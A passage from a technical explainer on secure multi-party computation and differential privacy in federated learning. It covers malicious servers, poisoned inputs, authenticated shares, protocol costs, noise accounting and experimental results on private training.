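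Registered identities help only if someone independent of the server checks that each one belongs to a separate, real client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a server could still select devices that an attacker has compromised. Sun and colleagues use public random numbers to assign users to committees after the users submit their data, so the server cannot choose a victim's committee. Their guarantee still holds only if the share of corrupt users in the whole population stays within a limit.

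Boenisch and colleagues conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own devices to protect themselves. This is reasonable advice for phone owners, who cannot see who else is in a round, but five banks that know one another can check the list of participants themselves.

### Errors added inside the computation

Jagielski and colleagues studied servers that train a model on secret shares. Such a server sees neither the data nor the weights, but in nearly all honest-but-curious protocols it can add an error to the result of a multiplication. In the earlier example of Beaver's method, two servers held the shares 76 and 8 of the product 84. If the first server continues with 81 instead of 76, the product becomes 89. The second server cannot detect the change, because 81 is as plausible a random share as 76. The cheating server must choose its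 error without access to either factor.

A server can use such errors to shift a gradient by a fixed amount, remove most of a record's influence on a neural network, or greatly exaggerate a record's influence. Exaggeration is the most harmful to privacy. In the earlier logistic regression step, the record had features (1, 2) and label 1, and the sigmoid gave a probability of 0.562. If a server adds 10,000 to this probability, the prediction error becomes 9,999.562 instead of −0.438. The gradient is the error times the features, so it is now far larger than the old weights, and the new weights are about −4,999.3 and −9,999.7. Their ratio is almost exactly 1 to 2, so anyone who receives the model learns the ratio between the secret record's features.

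A smaller exaggeration leaves the model usable but makes membership inference easier. It pushes the model towards an arbitrary label for the chosen record, which then affects the model like a mislabelled example, and such outliers are easier to detect. The table gives some of the results:

| Goal | Measured effect | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hidden trigger in logistic regression | almost every input with the trigger misclassified | fell by at most 2.3% |
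| Infer membership from logistic regression on Texas hospital records | 76% of members found instead of 3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1% | varied by dataset, from almost no loss to 8% on average |
| Reconstruct an image from logistic regression | average pixel error of 1.7% | fell to 10%, the level of random guessing |
| Harm one participant in a neural network on census data | accuracy for California fell by 7.2 percentage points | fell by 2.7 points for the other states |

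The share of members found at this false positive rate rose by a factor of 2 to 58 across the six combinations of dataset and model tested for membership inference.

These results weaken the argument from reputation. An accuracy test would expose the reconstruction attack, but a party that valued the data more than its reputation might accept being caught. The same test could easily miss a hidden trigger or some of the membership attacks, because the partners do not know how accurate an honestly trained model would have been.

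The experiments simulated MPC in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and used only small models. The attacker needs access to the finished model, and it can target a particular person's record only if it knows when training will use that record. These requirements make the attacks harder to carry out but no easier to detect.

### How servers can detect an altered share

Actively secure protocols protect against parties that deviate from their instructions. Many use authenticated shares, in which every secret value comes with a secret tag. The tag is the value multiplied by a key that the servers hold only as shares, so no server knows the key. A server that changes a value must change the tag to match, which it cannot do without the key.

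The next table continues the example, with all numbers modulo 101. After opening a value, each server multiplies it by its share of the key and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. If the value is correct, the two differences add up to zero.

| | First server | Second server | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Key | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Tag (key × value) | 50 | 28 | 78 |
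| Check if the servers open 84 | 87 | 14 | 0 |
| Check if the first server makes it 89 | 88 | 30 | 17 |

To pass the check, the first server would have to add 5 × 37 to its share of the tag, and it has only a 1 in 101 chance of guessing that amount. Real systems use much longer keys, which make the chance negligible. Both servers must commit to their results before either announces one, so that the cheater cannot wait for the other server's result and choose a number to match.

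The tags of two values add up to the tag of their sum, so the servers can still add values without communicating. Beaver's method multiplies using only additions, public factors and the two opened differences, so the servers can check those differences in the same way.

The servers must also make sure that the triples are correct, meaning that $c$ really equals $ab$. They can do this by sacrificing a second triple, $(a', b', c')$. After both triples exist, the servers draw a random number $r$, open $\rho = ra - a'$ and $\sigma = b - b'$, and check that

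$$rc - c' - \rho b' - \sigma a' - \rho\sigma = 0.$$

If $c$ is wrong by $e$ and $c'$ by $e'$, the left-hand side equals $re - e'$. With arithmetic modulo a large prime, a wrong $c$ passes for only one value of $r$, which the cheater could not have predicted. If the check passes, the servers discard the second triple and use the first.

Three servers with overlapping shares can check the final addition of updates with less overhead, because two servers hold each share and a cheater can alter only its own copy. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), each server reconstructs the new model and compares a fingerprint of it with the others'. If one server has tampered with its shares, the fingerprints differ.

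### What active security costs

The overhead depends on what a protocol guarantees and who may collude. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers to add up clients' updates after checking that no update is too large. The clients prepare the triples, which the servers verify by sacrifice. Clients also supply most of the servers' random numbers, so each client can predict part of what the servers should send each other and give them a fingerprint of it. The honest server stops if the actual messages do not match the fingerprint.

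Protecting privacy against a malicious server in this way takes 7–25% longer than running the same system with an honest-but-curious server. The privacy guarantee holds even if the malicious server colludes with clients, but it does not cover correctness, so that server can still falsify the sum. Within a single aggregation, this error reveals nothing because, as Rathee and colleagues argue, it does not depend on any honest client's update. But a false sum also changes the model that clients receive in the next round, and a manipulated model can make their updates more revealing.

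Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFL*, protect correctness as well, using authenticated shares. They report 25–79% more runtime than ELSA, but this applies only if no server colludes with a client. The next table gives their measurements for 40 clients and 100,000 weights, without the preparation work that can be done in advance:

| Protocol | Runtime | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 GB |
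| AlphaFL, no collusion | 7.2 seconds | 3.1 GB |
| AlphaFL, one server may collude with clients | 111 seconds | 129 GB |

When AlphaFL allowed for collusion, it took 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA across all tests. This is the fairer comparison because ELSA's privacy guarantee also allows for collusion.

Both systems only add up updates that clients have computed themselves. Training on secret shares involves far more multiplications, so designers look for parts they can leave unprotected. Jagielski and colleagues suggest applying active security only to the sigmoid or its multiclass equivalent, which takes less than 1% of the computing time in one system. This would stop their membership attack, but they warn that attackers might adapt.

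Sun and colleagues compute gradients with an honest-but-curious protocol and apply active security only when they check and add up the gradients. For a model with about 500 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a user's computing time per training step rises from under 350 to under 700 milliseconds. Limiting active security to these steps saves computation, but their ideal functionality allows the adversary to add errors to honest users' gradients as long as the results pass the check. A limit on gradient size would block a gradient inflated by a factor of 10,000, but smaller changes could pass.

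### Poisoned inputs

Even full active security lets every party choose its own input. In the ideal process, a corrupt hospital can send invented patient records to the trusted party, which trains on them along with everyone else's records and returns the model. A real protocol that gives the same result is secure by definition, because the simulator only has to pass the invented records on to the trusted party.

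Besides making the model less accurate, invented records can make membership inference on other records easier. Jagielski and colleagues cite three studies showing that adding or removing some records can have this effect. In the earlier example of a patient's record, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% found 13.8% of members. If invented records widened the gap between the average losses with and without the patient's record from 1.0 to 1.5, the same test would find about 46%. The attacker would have followed the protocol exactly, apart from lying about its data.

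Designers can add input checks to the target function, such as the limits on update size in ELSA and AlphaFL. These checks restrict what an attacker can submit, but a false record with plausible values and a wrong label can still pass a format check. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that size limits fail against some hidden triggers, especially those that affect only rare inputs.

Active security therefore closes some of the leaks in this section and leaves others open:

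| Source of the leak | Effect of active security |
|---|---|
| Errors added to multiplications | closed, if it covers every multiplication |
| Different models for different clients | closed only if the certified function requires one common model |
| One harmful model for all clients | open, unless clients can verify how the server produced the model |
| False clients | open once they exceed the number of corrupt parties that the proof allows |
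| Poisoned inputs | open, apart from inputs that the function itself rejects |
| Correct sums and the finished model | open, because they are specified outputs |

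## Adding differential privacy inside the secure computation

A protocol that withstands every form of cheating can still release an exact sum or model, and everything that output reveals. Designers can limit this leak only by changing the function the protocol computes. If the trusted party in the ideal process adds suitable random noise to the result before announcing it, the announced result is differentially private. A short argument extends this guarantee to everything a coalition sees during the real protocol.

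### Joining the two guarantees

Suppose the function $f$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the protocol computes it with a total simulation error of $\delta'$, summed over all calls. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record, which belongs to a party outside the coalition. $V(D)$ is the coalition's view of the real protocol, and $S(f(D))$ is the simulator's imitation of it. For every set $T$ of possible views,

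$$\begin{aligned} P(V(D) \in T) &\le P(S(f(D)) \in T) + \delta' \\ &\le e^{\varepsilon} P(S(f(D')) \in T) + \delta + \delta' \\ &\le e^{\varepsilon} P(V(D') \in T) + \delta + (e^{\varepsilon}+1)\,\delta'. \end{aligned}$$

The view is therefore $(\varepsilon, \delta + (e^{\varepsilon} + 1)\delta')$-differentially private. The top and bottom lines switch between the real view and the simulated one, introducing an error of $\delta'$ each time. The middle line uses post-processing, the property that no calculation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee. The simulator is such a calculation. It also uses the coalition's own inputs, but these are the same in $D$ and $D'$.

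*On the Round Complexity of the Shuffle Model* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general lemma with the same bound. The lemma applies when a secure sub-protocol replaces a call to the trusted party in a hybrid-model protocol. It requires only that the coalition's view of the hybrid-model protocol, including the trusted party's answers, is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The function the trusted party computes doesn't have to be private by itself, which is useful because secure multiplication adds no noise. A training protocol may open values in every round, provided that all the opened values together are differentially private. The lemma covers one call, but a designer can apply it to each call in turn, and the errors add up.

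Beimel and colleagues apply the lemma to parties whose messages pass through a channel that shuffles their order. With an honest majority, these parties can compute any differentially private function in two rounds, as long as its inputs and randomness are finite.

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}+1$ makes simulation errors more harmful when ε is large:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}+1$ | Added to δ if $\delta' = 2^{-40}$ | Added to δ if $\delta' = 0.0009$ |
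|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |
| 8 | 2,982 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | more than 1 |
| 13.69 | 882,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | more than 1 |

The error of 0.0009 is the earlier bound for a billion multiplications, each with an error of $2^{-40}$. Designers often set δ to about $10^{-5}$, so even at ε = 1 this error would make δ about 300 times as large. The bottom row uses the highest ε among Google's keyboard models, whose δ was $10^{-10}$. If a protocol with a total error of $2^{-40}$ had produced those models, the error would have added far more than $10^{-10}$ to δ.

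### Protection against realistic attackers

The derivation assumes that the real and simulated views are statistically close, which many protocols cannot guarantee. Secure aggregation, for example, hides individual updates only from a server with limited computing power. Noise spread over the whole sum would give each client little protection against a more powerful server.

Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, relaxed the definition so that it covers only attackers with limited computing power. In one version, a test $A$ examines the output $g(D)$ and answers 0 or 1, and every efficient test must satisfy

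$$P(A(g(D)) = 1) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(g(D')) = 1) + \delta.$$

The three-line derivation still works if we replace the set $T$ with an efficient test and let $\delta'$ be the largest difference that any such test can detect between the real and simulated views.

Another version requires an algorithm with ordinary differential privacy whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from those of $g$. This suits MPC, because designers often specify a noisy ideal functionality and prove that their protocol imitates it. Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *SoK: Computational and Distributed Differential Privacy for MPC*, note that the strongest definition of this kind originally assumed δ = 0 and perfectly correct results. Practical protocols often provide neither, so applied researchers adapt the definition without saying so.

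The imitation version implies the test-based version, apart from a negligible increase in δ, but the reverse does not hold. According to Meisingseth and Rechberger, *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) showed this under unusual but plausible cryptographic assumptions. A training protocol that imitates an ordinary noisy function satisfies both versions, so the difference does not affect it.

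With cryptography, δ cannot be exactly zero, because an attacker always has a tiny chance of guessing a key. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, consider the effect negligible at typical security levels such as $2^{-128}$.

### Errors that stay small and losses that grow

Security and differential privacy both have composition rules, but the quantities that accumulate behave differently. In a secure protocol, simulation errors accumulate, and designers can shrink them with little overhead. Making random masks 40 bits longer reduces the error per call about a trillionfold.

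Privacy loss depends on what the outputs reveal about a record, so longer masks do not reduce it. The basic rule for several releases is to add their values of ε and δ. Suppose a training run reveals 10,000 noisy gradients, and the noise in each has a standard deviation 100 times the most that one record can contribute. Each release has an ε of about 0.049 at a δ of $10^{-9}$. By this rule, the whole run has an ε of about 490 at a δ of $10^{-5}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

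The basic rule greatly overstates the privacy loss here. If a record contributes to every gradient, an attacker can add up all 10,000 outputs. The record's contribution becomes up to 10,000 times as large, but the noise grows only 100-fold because independent noise partly cancels. The run therefore reveals as much as one release whose noise equals the record's largest contribution, which has an ε of about 4.4 at the same δ. Designers use more precise accounting methods, such as Rényi differential privacy, to capture this slower growth in privacy loss.

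The privacy loss still grows without limit as training continues. A run four times as long would have an ε of about 10, and keeping ε at 4.4 would require twice as much noise in every round.

A privacy claim must therefore cover the whole run. *The power of synergy in differential privacy* (2019) defines privacy over everything a party's messages reveal during a protocol. The paper contrasts this with an older definition that bounds each answer separately, so that a protocol with $d$ rounds has a total loss of $d\varepsilon$.

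### Clipping

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the result. A gradient can be arbitrarily long, so differentially private training first shortens any gradient $g_j$ that exceeds a limit $K$:

$$\bar g_j = g_j \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{K}{\lVert g_j \rVert}\right).$$

With $K = 1$, clipping scales the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). The trainer then sums the clipped gradients of the batch, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma K$ to each entry of the sum, and updates the weights with the result. A lower $K$ reduces the noise but distorts more gradients, so it can also harm accuracy.

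Clipping is slow because it requires a separate gradient for every example, while ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients. In an experiment by Capano and colleagues, a simple implementation of clipping made training a three-layer network up to 200 times slower, without cryptography. Under MPC, the servers must also compute a square root and a division on secret shares for each example.

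In logistic regression, the servers don't have to clip gradients if each data owner scales its records to a length of at most 1 before sharing them. The gradient of one example is its prediction error multiplied by its features. With the clipped line from the earlier training step, the error always lies between −1 and 1, so no gradient can be longer than 1, apart from small rounding errors. This works when owners hold complete records and scale them honestly.

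In federated averaging, each client can clip its whole update outside MPC. The noise then provides client-level protection. The server cannot see whether a client has clipped its update, so protocols such as ELSA check the size of updates under MPC.

Designers could also add noise only once, to the finished weights. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Byrd and Polychroniadou use a limit of $2/(nk\alpha)$ on how much one record can change the weights, where $n$ is the number of parties, $k$ the size of the smallest dataset and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. Nobody has a comparable practical limit for deep networks, whose weights depend on the data in more complicated ways, so most systems add noise to gradients.

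### Who adds the noise

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so if one server draws all the noise, the published model may be private towards everyone except that server.

In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own data, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. The total noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of clients, so with 10,000 clients it is about 100 times what a trusted server would add. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system of this kind that received billions of reports but could not detect a signal common to a million users.

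MPC allows the parties to add the smaller amount of noise without anyone learning the noise value. Each server contributes secret random bits, and the combination is random as long as one server is honest. The servers then turn these bits into shares of a Gaussian number. *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2024) compares protocols for this and describes their accuracy as comparable to that of a trusted server. *Practical Two-party Computational Differential Privacy with Active Security* (Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid, 2025) studies the case of two data holders who may deviate from the protocol.

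Sampling noise on secret shares has high overhead, and limited numerical precision can distort the noise distribution. Designers can include this error in the privacy parameter δ. Capano and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and none sampled gradient noise jointly under MPC, probably because of the overhead.

The cheaper option is for every client to add a small part of the noise before secure aggregation. If ten clients each add Gaussian noise with a variance of $\sigma^2/10$, the sum has a variance of $\sigma^2$. Colluding clients know their own parts and can subtract them, and clients that drop out contribute none:

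| What happens | Clients whose noise still protects the sum | Share of the planned variance |
|---|---|---|
| All ten clients are honest and finish | 10 | 100% |
| Three clients collude | 7 | 70% |
| Three clients collude and two others drop out | 5 | 50% |
| Nine clients collude | 1 | 10% |

With 70% of the planned variance, the noise has 84% of its planned standard deviation. A single release planned for ε = 1 at δ = $10^{-5}$ would then have an ε of about 1.2. To prevent this, each client can add noise with variance $\sigma^2/7$ instead of $\sigma^2/10$. If all ten clients are honest, the total variance is then 43% higher than necessary. Allowing for two dropouts as well would raise each client's variance to $\sigma^2/5$ and could double the total.

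Two servers can also add the noise together. In *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, each server draws its own noise and secret-shares it, and the servers add both sets to the secret-shared total. Each set is enough to protect the result by itself, so a curious server gains little by subtracting its own. Using both sets doubles the variance of the added noise.

### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, so ordinary Gaussian noise, which takes fractional values, can't be added directly. In the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, clients round their clipped updates and add whole-number noise. The probability of drawing the number $k$ is proportional to $e^{-k^2/(2s^2)}$, where $s$ sets the amount of noise. The sum of several such draws doesn't follow exactly the same type of distribution, but the difference is tiny if $s$ is not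 too small.

Rounding a clipped update can push it back over the clipping limit. Suppose an update has a million entries and a client rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.001. Each entry moves by at most 0.0005, but together these changes can lengthen the update by up to 0.5. If the clipping limit was 1, the noise must be scaled for an update of length 1.5. Rounding to multiples of 0.00001 reduces the extra length to at most 0.005, but the entries are then encoded as larger integers, which take more communication to send.

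A noisy total can also become so large that it wraps around. This makes the result inaccurate but doesn't weaken privacy, because the wrapping is applied to a total that already contains the noise.

### Noise that cancels across rounds

The final weights depend on the sum of the gradients from all rounds, so the noise accumulates in the model. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 100. A trainer can reduce this total by subtracting part of the earlier noise in later rounds, a method called the matrix mechanism.

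Let the rows of $X$ hold the gradients of successive rounds, and let $A$ be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The trainer writes $A$ as a product $BC$ and, with fresh random noise $Z$, publishes

$$B(CX + Z) = A\,(X + C^{-1}Z).$$

On the right-hand side, each gradient receives a mixture of old and new noise. The amount of noise in $Z$ must match how much one record can change $CX$. If $C$ leaves $X$ unchanged, the noise is independent and accumulates to a standard deviation of 100, as before. If $C = A$, each running total contains only one draw, but a record from the first round affects all 10,000 totals, so each draw needs a standard deviation of 100. Choosing $B = C = A^{1/2}$ is a compromise. If training uses each record once, the final noise then has a standard deviation of about 4 for the same privacy guarantee.

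A central server that knows all the noise can do this easily, but clients that each add part of it cannot, because the clients in round 2 would have to subtract noise that other clients drew in round 1. *DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2025) solves this by having the clients in each round pass their gradients and noise as secret shares to the next group, which combines the shares and sends the server only the correctly noised result.

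The simplest way to pass on the shares would take up to 2.13 terabytes per client per round in their experiment with 64 clients and a next-word model. Their protocol needs much less:

| Method | Data per client and round | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secure aggregation | 16.2 MB | 0.06 seconds |
| DMM with a simpler noise pattern | 25.1 MB | 0.41 seconds |
| DMM with the most accurate noise pattern | 4.68 GB | 7.7 seconds |

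DMM was 5–6 percentage points more accurate than the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism and about as accurate as training with a trusted server. The simpler pattern is realistic for phones, but 4.68 gigabytes per round is too much. The protocol tolerates malicious clients and dropouts if together they make up clearly less than half of each group. Malicious clients can add errors to the result, but these errors cannot depend on the honest clients' gradients or noise, so they do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

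### Private training on vertically split data

Jin and colleagues combine these methods for clients that hold different columns of the same records. In their experiments, two clients each hold part of every image. Each client processes its part with ResNet-18, an image network already trained on public photographs, and obtains up to 1,000 numbers per image. It secret-shares these numbers among three servers, and the client that has the labels secret-shares the labels too. The servers use the replicated sharing described earlier.

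In the basic design, the clients' networks stay fixed, and the servers train only a final layer that combines the two representations. For each batch, they compute the following on shares:

1. the predictions and a separate gradient for each example
2. the length of each gradient and its clipped version
3. the sum of the clipped gradients plus noise, which they sampled under MPC before training
4. the new weights of the final layer

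The servers reveal nothing until training ends, when they publish the final layer. A simulator can therefore produce one server's view from that server's shares alone. The privacy analysis still counts the privacy loss from every step, as if an attacker saw each noisy gradient, so hiding the intermediate results improves security in practice but doesn't lower the calculated ε.

Random batches can lower the privacy loss, because an attacker doesn't know whether a record was used in a given step. But with vertically split data, the clients have already agreed on the order of the records and would recognise each batch. The servers therefore shuffle the shares before every pass over the data, so nobody knows which records are in the same batch. Another version keeps the batches fixed and uses correlated noise instead.

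One variant also updates the clients' networks. In every step, the servers reveal a noisy gradient for a chosen layer to the client that owns that layer. The gradient combines all the examples in the batch, so the client solves a system of linear equations to estimate how each example's representation should change. It then updates several small layers added to its network. The ideal functionality must include all these noisy gradients in its outputs.

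The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten image classes after 100 passes with networks trained on ImageNet. Without differential privacy, accuracy was 93.5%.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled batches, independent noise | 63.7% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| Fixed batches, correlated noise | 65.1% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Correlated noise, clients' networks updated | 66.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
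| Local differential privacy | 10.3% | 24.0% | 28.2% |

Local differential privacy at ε = 1 did no better than random guessing. The MPC versions were far more accurate, but still about 20 to 30 percentage points below training without privacy. More training did not always help. At ε = 1, the version with shuffled batches reached 69.4% accuracy after 20 passes over the data but only 63.7% after 100, because a longer run needs more noise per step to keep the same total ε.

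Using public data that more closely resembled the private images helped more than weakening the privacy guarantee. The shuffled version reached 80.2% at ε = 1 when Jin and colleagues trained the clients' networks on CIFAR-100, but only 73.9% at ε = 10 when they used ImageNet.

Two of the privacy proofs need more work. For the shuffled version, the calculation treats each batch as an independent random draw. But shuffling makes every record appear exactly once per pass, so the batches depend on one another and the true ε may be higher than reported. For the variant that updates the clients' networks, the proof assumes that changing one record changes only that record's gradient. But each client updates its network using exact derivatives from its own records, and the updated network processes all later examples, so one record can affect many other gradients. Clipping limits each of these changes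 but not their total. The version with fixed batches, correlated noise and unchanged client networks avoids both problems.

Jin and colleagues also tested membership inference at ε = 8. The attack's AUC fell from 0.68 without differential privacy to at most 0.52, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Their attack derives its threshold from a general population. A likelihood-ratio attack, which trains reference models for each record, might identify more training records.

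The next table gives running times for one batch of 128 images with ImageNet networks. Jin and colleagues ran the servers on a laptop and simulated the network connections.

| Method | Fast local network | Slower wide-area network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled batches | 14.9 seconds | 83.9 seconds | 474 MB |
| Fixed batches, correlated noise | 14.6 seconds | 82.6 seconds | 454 MB |
| Clients' networks updated | 132.8 seconds | 686.6 seconds | 6.2 GB |

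The paper's figures imply about 313 batches per pass, so 100 passes with shuffled batches would take more than five days on the fast network and about a month on the slower one. Updating the clients' neural networks would take about seven weeks on the fast network and eight months on the slower one. These estimates exclude preparation, which includes sampling more than 600 million noise values for the final layer. Leaving most of the neural network outside MPC makes the method feasible, but it is still slow for a final layer with only about 20,000 weights.

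### Deployed systems and official guidance

Large deployments use simpler functions than Jin and colleagues do. Google's earlier keyboard system needed only noisy sums of updates. Capano and colleagues report that Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph, so it can create personalised Memories.

Google's newer keyboard system, described earlier, uses protected processors instead of MPC. A program inside the processor can see all the data, so it can clip gradients and correlate noise across rounds without computing on secret shares. Because the program's code is public, outsiders can also check that it adds noise. But nobody can calculate the chance that someone breaks into a chip, so the hardware risk has no equivalent of the joining lemma's $\delta'$, which measures how far a protocol can fall short of the ideal process.

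NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, finalized in March 2025, presents a guarantee as a pyramid with ε and the protected unit, such as a record or a person, at the top. The lower layers include the correctness of the software, access controls and the parties users must trust. A small ε gives little protection if one of these layers fails. In a federated system, the guarantee therefore also depends on who can see the data before the noise is added, and on whether the calculation of ε covers the whole training run.

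### How much a large ε promises

Critics can reasonably object that an ε of 8 or more guarantees very little. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows one record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The general limit on membership inference is nearly useless at that level, since an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% could find more than 99.9% of members without violating it.

Part of the answer is that a single pair of ε and δ describes the protection poorly. If the noise is Gaussian, one can calculate the strongest possible attack directly. The next table does this at a false positive rate of 0.1%, treating the whole training run as one release with Gaussian noise:

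| Guarantee | Members found at most, general limit | Members found at most, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | more than 99.9% | 7.7% |
| ε = 13.69, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | more than 99.9% | 12% |

The bottom row has the highest ε of Google's keyboard models. Its protection is closer to the middle row's than you would expect from ε alone, because its δ is 100,000 times smaller. Values of ε can be compared only at the same δ, so developers should also publish the type and amount of noise.

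The Gaussian limits are still high. The 12% in the table is only slightly below the 13.8% of members that an attack on an unprotected model found at the same false positive rate in the earlier example of a patient's record. However, an attack can reach the Gaussian limit only under extreme conditions. The attacker must see every noisy gradient and know all the other records, and the target's gradient must be as long as clipping allows every time training uses the target's record. An attacker who sees only the final model knows much less, which may explain why Jin and colleagues measured so little leakage at ε = 8.

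The size of this gap between the limit and real attacks depends on the function and the number of participants. In the earlier example of five clients who publish an average, four of them can collude to find the fifth client's number. At ε = 10, the noise in the sum has an average size of 1, so the four can still estimate the fifth client's number, 5, to within about 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. In this example, the worst case actually occurs. A keyboard model trained by thousands of phones may leak far less than its ε allows, but a few banks that publish simple statistics should not count on such a margin. They need a small ε, and with so few participants the noise may make the result useless.
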